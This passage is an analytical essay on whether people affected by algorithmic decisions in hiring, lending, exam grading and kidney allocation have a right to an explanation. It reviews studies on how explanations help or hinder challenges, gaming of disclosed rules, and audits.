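Babic and colleagues also consider whether a fair procedure can justify an outcome. Suppose a hospital's queue has 50 older white patients in poor health in the first 50 places, followed by 50 young, healthy black patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that this order might be justifiable if the hospital had drawn lots. But the chance that a fair draw would put all the white patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹. Tom could reasonably reply that the draw had been rigged, and he would want to see how the hospital had conducted it.

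### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Some philosophers deny that Nora has a right to an explanation. According to Huang and Grote, critics such as Taylor object that the right would demand more transparency than we expect of service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice. Human recruiters often cannot say why they preferred one candidate, and their stated reasons may not be the real ones. If employers have to explain decisions made by software but not those made by people, they may choose a worse procedure because it carries fewer duties. Taylor also doubts that the explanations would work, because they may ignore the context of a decision or fail to identify the factors that determined the outcome.

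Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue against a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, an explanation based on public reason, or an explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science and social policy.

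Vredenburgh can answer the charge of a double standard because her argument applies to any institution whose fairness depends on people being able to look after their own interests, including institutions without computers, such as Kafka's court. Human decision-makers already have to give reasons in many settings. British employers, for example, must tell a dismissed employee why if the employee asks. If recruiters can now say less than software vendors would have to, one remedy is to require more of recruiters.

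Software can also affect more people than a recruiter can, which is a reason to treat it differently. A biased recruiter affects the applicants at one company, but a vendor's design choice can affect applicants at every company that uses the software. Nora might impress the next recruiter, but the same software would probably reject her again. This argument justifies a higher standard for widely used systems, including rules that people wrote by hand, but not for a small company's own software.

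Vredenburgh's reply about cost is weaker. She argues that software can meet a demand for explanation cheaply because computer scientists have developed methods for describing complex models in simpler terms. But those methods can disagree about the same model, and checking which is right may not be cheap. It costs much less to state the target variable, the source of the training data and the reasons for choosing them, and nobody has to understand the network to do it.

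Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is therefore more convincing against detailed explanations of individual results. Stewart's collection of legal cases partly supports it, since people who had access to evidence about a system won almost as often without an explanation as with one. But those people were contesting decisions in court or before regulators. An audit can show citizens that a score's false-positive rates are 47 and 20 per cent, but they still need the decision-maker's reasons to argue about whether that difference is acceptable.

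### What happened when people did deliberate

Americans have argued in public about how to rank patients for donated kidneys. In 2007 UNOS, the organization that runs the national transplant network, held a forum on a proposal to favour those who would gain the most years of life from a transplant. Critics objected that this would disadvantage older patients. Over the following years, planners published simulations of how different rules would change each age and racial group's share of kidneys.

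The rule that took effect in December 2014 matched only the best fifth of kidneys with the patients whom doctors expected to live longest. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped people whose doctors had been slow to put them on the list. Babic and colleagues describe the present system as an attempt to balance competing moral considerations. The simulations let people argue about the objective itself, which an explanation of one patient's rank would not have done. The process took seven years, longer than most employers would wait to adopt hiring software.

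In England, the public argument over the 2020 exam grades began only after pupils had received them. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and the regulator, Ofqual, adjusted the grades teachers proposed with a formula that relied heavily on each school's past results. About 39 per cent of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had proposed. Ofqual published a long technical report on the day pupils received their grades, and critics noticed that the formula left teachers' grades unchanged in very small classes, which were more common in private schools. Pupils protested, and four days after the grades came out, the government restored the teachers' grades.

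The pupils did not need the exact calculation explained to see what was wrong. Anyone who knew the rule could understand that a school's past record is a poor basis for judging an individual. Huang and Grote also cite this example. But the number of disappointed families probably contributed at least as much to the protests as the technical report did, so the case does not show how much the explanation mattered.

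The public comment process for proposed regulations gives people information earlier. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, explain their reasons and legal authority for it, and invite comments. Vredenburgh regards this as a working example of normative explanation, because few people could say anything useful about a technical rule without knowing its purpose. But agencies do not have to follow the majority of comments. The CFPB ended disparate-impact claims in lending even though most comments opposed the change.

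Workers may have more influence if they can negotiate. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) recommends that companies keep a public register of every algorithm that affects how they manage people. For each one, the company would state in plain language:

- what it is for, and why the company preferred it to other options
- what data it learned from
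- how important each input is
- how much authority human reviewers have to change its decisions.

This would answer several of the questions Nora could ask. Privacy International wants the register to be open to job candidates as well as workers. It also wants collective agreements to give workers access to more information, in confidence if necessary. A union could then bargain over what the software rewards, but a rejected applicant like Nora would usually have no union to bargain for her.

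## Where the aims of explanation conflict

The five aims on Kasirzadeh's 2019 list require different explanations for different people. A public register, for example, would help people debate whether a company should use hiring software. But it would not help a recruiter judge when to doubt Nora's score, and an auditor would need far more detail.

| Aim | Audience | What to explain | Form required | Test of success |
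|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Decision subjects and the public | The result | A short, plain reason | People go along with the decision |
| Trust | Staff who use scores | When a score is likely to be wrong | A warning about the case in hand | Staff follow good advice and override bad advice |
| Validation | Developers and auditors | How the model treats everyone | Complete technical detail | They find errors that ordinary tests miss |
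| Accountability | Decision subjects, regulators and courts | The decision, and who answers for it | A specific record that someone can check | Someone gets a wrong decision reversed or penalized |
| Deliberation | Everyone with a stake in the system | The target variable, features and threshold, and why the decision-maker chose them | Public reasons in plain language | People can argue about the system and change it |

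Researchers often judge explanations by general qualities rather than by tests like these. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* presents a paper by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and the post's author, who argue that people should design and evaluate explanations for a specific purpose.

### One refusal explained four ways

The imaginary lender refused an applicant with an income of 30,000 euros, a debt ratio of 45 per cent and 8 months in her job, because she scored 19 and needed 30. Suppose the lender also knows that its formula tends to underrate people who have just changed jobs. It could write four true explanations:

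- For acceptance, to the applicant: "We judged your application by the same rules as everyone else's, and on this occasion we could not approve it."
- For trust, on the loan officer's screen: "Score 19, pass mark 30. The formula often underrates people who have just changed jobs, so check her work history."
- For validation, to an auditor: "2 × 30 − 45 + 0.5 × 8 = 19. Pass mark 30. Records of past loans attached."
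- For accountability, to the applicant: "We refused because your debt ratio, which we recorded as 45 per cent, was too high, and your income, which we recorded as 30,000 euros, was too low. Our credit manager is responsible for this decision and will review it if you ask."

The letter written for acceptance does not serve accountability, because it gives no figure that an applicant could correct if someone had mistyped their debt ratio. The note to the loan officer does not serve acceptance, because it would give an applicant who read it a good reason to object. The auditor's version might not serve trust if the lender gave it to loan officers. In the experiments on apartment prices, people who saw a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting an obvious mistake. The letter written for accountability does not serve deliberation, because it gives no reason for judging people by income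 and debts or for setting the pass mark at 30.

### How a satisfying explanation can prevent a justified complaint

The lender could put all four explanations in one letter, but knowing more about a decision does not always help people judge it better. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, in which 8,860 adults were asked to imagine that they were each of five credit applicants. An algorithm had rightly approved one, rightly refused another and wrongly refused the other three. For each decision, participants saw the applicant's profile and an explanation, then chose whether to accept or challenge the result. They earned money for correct answers.

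One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them. A second group saw only the features it had used, how important each one was, and whether it helped or harmed the applicant. A third also saw further details about these features, such as where the data came from. A fourth saw all of this and the exact rule. The percentages below are approximate.

| Share of people who | All available data | Features used | Features with details | Details and exact rule |
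|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too much on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

In the third row, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £280,000 because it never considered income. People who saw the exact rule were the least likely to challenge this, but the most likely to feel they had enough information. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether it is a good rule. They also suggest that more information makes errors harder to spot.

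About 94 per cent of every group accepted the correct refusal, so the people who saw all the available data were not just more suspicious. But every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that explaining a decision is worse than not explaining it. The participants were also not contesting refusals of their own. Still, a lender that chose its letters by asking customers whether they had enough information might choose the version that most discouraged justified complaints.

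Staff may have a similar problem. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The research suggests that people may make worse decisions when an AI explains its reasoning than when it only gives a recommendation.

### Why a short account is not enough for an auditor

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use a light switch to distinguish two kinds of understanding. Functional understanding is knowing that flipping the switch turns on the bulb. Structural understanding is knowing how the circuit works, which also helps with other devices. An applicant who only wants to know what to change needs a functional understanding of the lender's formula, but an auditor needs a structural one to work out how the formula treats other people.

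Suppose the lender also gives its ten-point bonus to applicants who have both a high income and a long time in the job. The refused applicant is far from meeting either condition, so the lender can leave the bonus out of her letter without misleading her. But an auditor who collected a hundred letters like hers would not discover the bonus, and so could not check whether it disadvantaged people with career breaks.

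Martens and colleagues note that the detail developers need may overwhelm other users, while an explanation simple enough for those users may not satisfy a regulator. The lender therefore cannot resolve the conflict by sending everyone the auditor's explanation.

### Secrets and gaming

A single counterfactual can reveal a lender's threshold for income, as Martens and colleagues point out. Giving people several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, can reveal much more. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that any one of three changes would have been just enough: an income of 35,500 euros, a debt ratio of 34 or 30 months in the job. It follows that 5,500 euros of income, 11 points of debt ratio and 22 months in the job are worth the same. A thousand euros therefore counts for twice as much as a point of debt ratio and four times as much as a month. A competitor who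 saw the letter and guessed that the lender used a weighted sum could write its rule as

4 × income − 2 × debt ratio + months in the job ≥ 60

This approves exactly the same people as the original formula. The lender would have given away its whole rule in one helpful letter.

Applicants who know the rule may also game it by raising their score without becoming more likely to repay. The refused applicant could pay off her credit card with money borrowed from her brother. If the lender records only formal debts, her debt ratio falls although she owes as much as before. If many people did this, the debt ratio would predict repayment less well. The lender might then have to raise its threshold and refuse some people who had not gamed the rule.

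The problem extends beyond credit. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) cites research on the manipulation of test scores and eligibility for social programmes. It also cites research that predicts repayment from mobile phone use, which applicants could probably change more easily than their income.

But not every change in response to a disclosed rule is gaming. If the applicant pays off her debts from her savings, she raises her score and also becomes a safer borrower. Other features, such as age, are ones that no applicant can change. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to hide or drop features that are easy to fake, but not to keep the whole formula secret.

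### Advice that treats the refusal as correct

A lender can tell the applicant that she needed to earn 5,500 euros more, but it would be equally true that she would have got the loan if the threshold had been 19. Advice on recourse treats the lender's choices as fixed and covers only what she could change. An applicant who follows it may never ask whether the threshold was reasonable or whether her record was correct.

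Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that post-hoc explanations can give people a false sense of control over decisions made about them. If it seems that an applicant could have changed the result, others may hold her partly responsible for it, although she had no say in how the system works.

People may also blame the software itself. Lima and colleagues draw on the philosopher Scanlon, who sees blame as a response to the reasons behind someone's conduct. On this account, a system that appears to give reasons will seem a suitable target for blame, and blaming it draws attention away from its developers. Companies could exploit this by using algorithms and the people the decisions are about as scapegoats.

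In several experiments that Lima and colleagues describe, people blamed algorithms for harm. In one, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. But people blamed algorithms whether or not the algorithms were explainable, so the results are weaker evidence that explanations make the problem worse.

### When the explainer and the applicant have opposed interests

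An explanation that exposes a fault in a lender's model helps the developers, but the lender has less reason to send it to an applicant who might sue. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a situation cooperative if everyone involved wants the same thing, as when a company works with doctors on software to detect skin cancer. It calls a situation adversarial if the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests, and argues that post-hoc explanations do not work in such situations.

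They argue that an explanation can help someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true. People who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to give true explanations, because they lose each other's trust if their explanations turn out to be false. But an applicant may hear from a lender only once, and the lender knows she could use the explanation against it.

A lender can protect itself without lying. It can choose the explanation method, its settings and the people it compares the applicant with. It can even choose between equally accurate models that lead to different explanations.

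For each person in a dataset of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations of the prediction made by a common type of complex model. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant using one model and tried them on another of similar accuracy, fewer than half still worked.

Another test compared a model trained on medical records with the correct diagnoses and a model trained on the same records with random diagnoses. The first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart in the examples shown. A plausible explanation may therefore reveal little about whether a model has learned anything useful.

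Bordt and colleagues cite several studies showing that companies can also make explanations misleading on purpose. But their argument does not depend on deliberate manipulation, since a lender can protect itself just by choosing among methods that experts consider reasonable. An outside examiner would struggle to prove that the lender should have chosen a different one.

The examiner would also need to query the system to check whether the lender's explanations had anything to do with its decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do that, she no longer needs the explanations. She can test the system directly, for example by comparing how it treats men and women in a dataset she chooses.

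An examiner still has to know what to test, and an explanation can give her ideas. The readable rule about asthma alerted researchers to a problem they had not been looking for. But those researchers wanted to find errors in their own model, whereas a lender that expects a lawsuit has little reason to give the examiner a useful clue. She can check any single counterfactual with one query, but she cannot easily check why the lender chose that one over the other hundred.

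### Loan officers who avoid explanations

Explanations can reveal bias to people who read them. In a loan task described in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped people notice bias that came directly from a protected characteristic. But staff who benefit from biased advice may not want to read the explanations.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this with real loans of 10,000 dollars from a private American lender. The 2,512 participants (a count given in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*; Rand, 2026) acted as loan officers and considered pairs of unemployed borrowers. An AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could fund only the low-risk borrower, as the AI recommended, or approve both.

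According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, the plan Chan (2025) registered beforehand, included several kinds of explanation. One listed only financial reasons for the high risk, and another also listed race and gender. Some participants received a hint about which kind of factor the AI might have used before they chose whether to see an explanation.

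In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45 per cent chose to see explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap almost vanished when the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, which the registered plan specified as whether their phone numbers were odd or even.

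Seeing that race and gender had contributed to the higher predicted risk made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Not knowing this could let participants who were paid for repayment follow the AI with a clearer conscience, but other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. When participants could pay to reduce someone else's bonus, they imposed penalties 51 per cent higher on those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had mattered.

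Online participants with a dollar at stake may behave differently from professional loan officers, who have larger bonuses but also legal duties. The payment scheme also accounts for only a small part of the avoidance, since more than half of all participants skipped the explanations when they had the choice.

A second experiment suggests another reason. Chan asked participants how much they would pay to learn whether an AI had rated a borrower high-risk because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could discount the AI's warning if it had penalized the gap. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the researchers guided them through this reasoning.

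A lender that offers explanations on request may therefore learn little about bias from the staff best placed to notice it. The lender could require those staff to read the explanations, or give the task to someone whose pay does not depend on repayment.

### Separate explanations, readable models and outside audits

A lender could write a different explanation for each audience. The applicant would get a short letter, and the auditor would get the formula and data, in confidence if necessary, as European courts can now examine trade secrets. This would remove most of the conflict between short and complete accounts, and make it harder for applicants to game the formula. But the lender would still write the applicant's letter and could use it to soothe her or choose the least awkward reason, so an auditor would have to check the letters against the formula.

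One audience may also need more than one explanation. In the FCA's experiment, people noticed wrong data slightly more often when they saw the features the algorithm had used, but noticed flawed rules more often when they saw all the available data. Applicants do not know in advance which kind of error to look for.

A justification of the procedure has to be open to everyone, because giving each group a different explanation can make deliberation harder. Suppose the lender told applicants that it set a high threshold to protect them from debt, and told investors that it did so to raise profits. Each group might accept the reason it was given, but the two groups could not properly debate the threshold until they had compared those reasons.

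Rudin recommends interpretable models, which need no simplified stand-in that could differ from the model itself. Bordt and colleagues expect that large parts of their criticism would not apply to such models, but they knew of no research that had tested them between parties with opposed interests. Whoever gives the explanation would still have some choice over which reasons to present, because even the imaginary lender's one-line formula gave different main reasons depending on the comparison. A short formula is also easier to copy and to game.

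A readable rule does not guarantee that people will question it. The FCA's algorithm was a decision tree, and the people who saw its exact rule were the worst at challenging refusals caused by its flaws. A readable rule also leaves the choice of target variable unexplained.

Independent audits deal better with opposed interests and with staff who avoid explanations, provided the lender does not choose the auditor or control the fee. They also let the lender keep its formula secret from competitors. But Bordt and colleagues warn that an examiner would need considerable staff and resources to check a system built by a large team, even with access to the source code and training data. They add that researchers do not yet know exactly what an examiner can establish by querying a system alone.

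An audit also does little to help an applicant if someone mistyped her income. She is the person most likely to notice the mistake, so she still needs to see her own record.

An auditor can establish facts that matter to a justification, for example that the lender turns away nine good borrowers for every default it avoids. But more testing cannot show whether this ratio is acceptable. The lender has to defend it, and the people it refuses may reasonably disagree.

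### Whether explanation is the wrong demand

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that a right to an explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good. They begin by asking why the law makes decision-makers give reasons, and find four purposes:

- to produce better and fairer decisions
- to let people challenge decisions through due process
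- to respect the person concerned, and the decision-maker, as people who act for reasons
- to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

Giving reasons serves these purposes largely by affecting how a human decides. A judge who must write an opinion has to think more slowly and may worry about criticism from colleagues or a higher court. The duty to give reasons can therefore improve a decision before anyone reads them. Software has no reputation to protect, and the imaginary lender's formula would give the applicant 19 whether or not the lender had to write to her afterwards.

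Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations for people affected by AI decisions do little for the first three purposes but serve the fourth very well. They consider this dangerous because language models can produce persuasive reasons that may not be reliable. People would then defer to a system without the protection that reasons are supposed to provide. They urge regulators to look for other ways to achieve the same goals.

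They may be too pessimistic about due process, since an applicant who learns what income the lender recorded can correct an error, whether a person or a program wrote the letter. Their argument about better decisions also leaves out the people who build and choose the software. A duty to explain can affect which formula a lender adopts, even though it cannot make the formula itself more careful. When the CFPB insisted on accurate reasons for refusals, it gave lenders a motive to avoid models they could not explain.

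The argument is therefore stronger against explanations of single results than against a duty to justify the procedure. A manager who has to justify to applicants, regulators and the press why the procedure uses time in the job is in much the same position as the judge, and might decide to stop using it.
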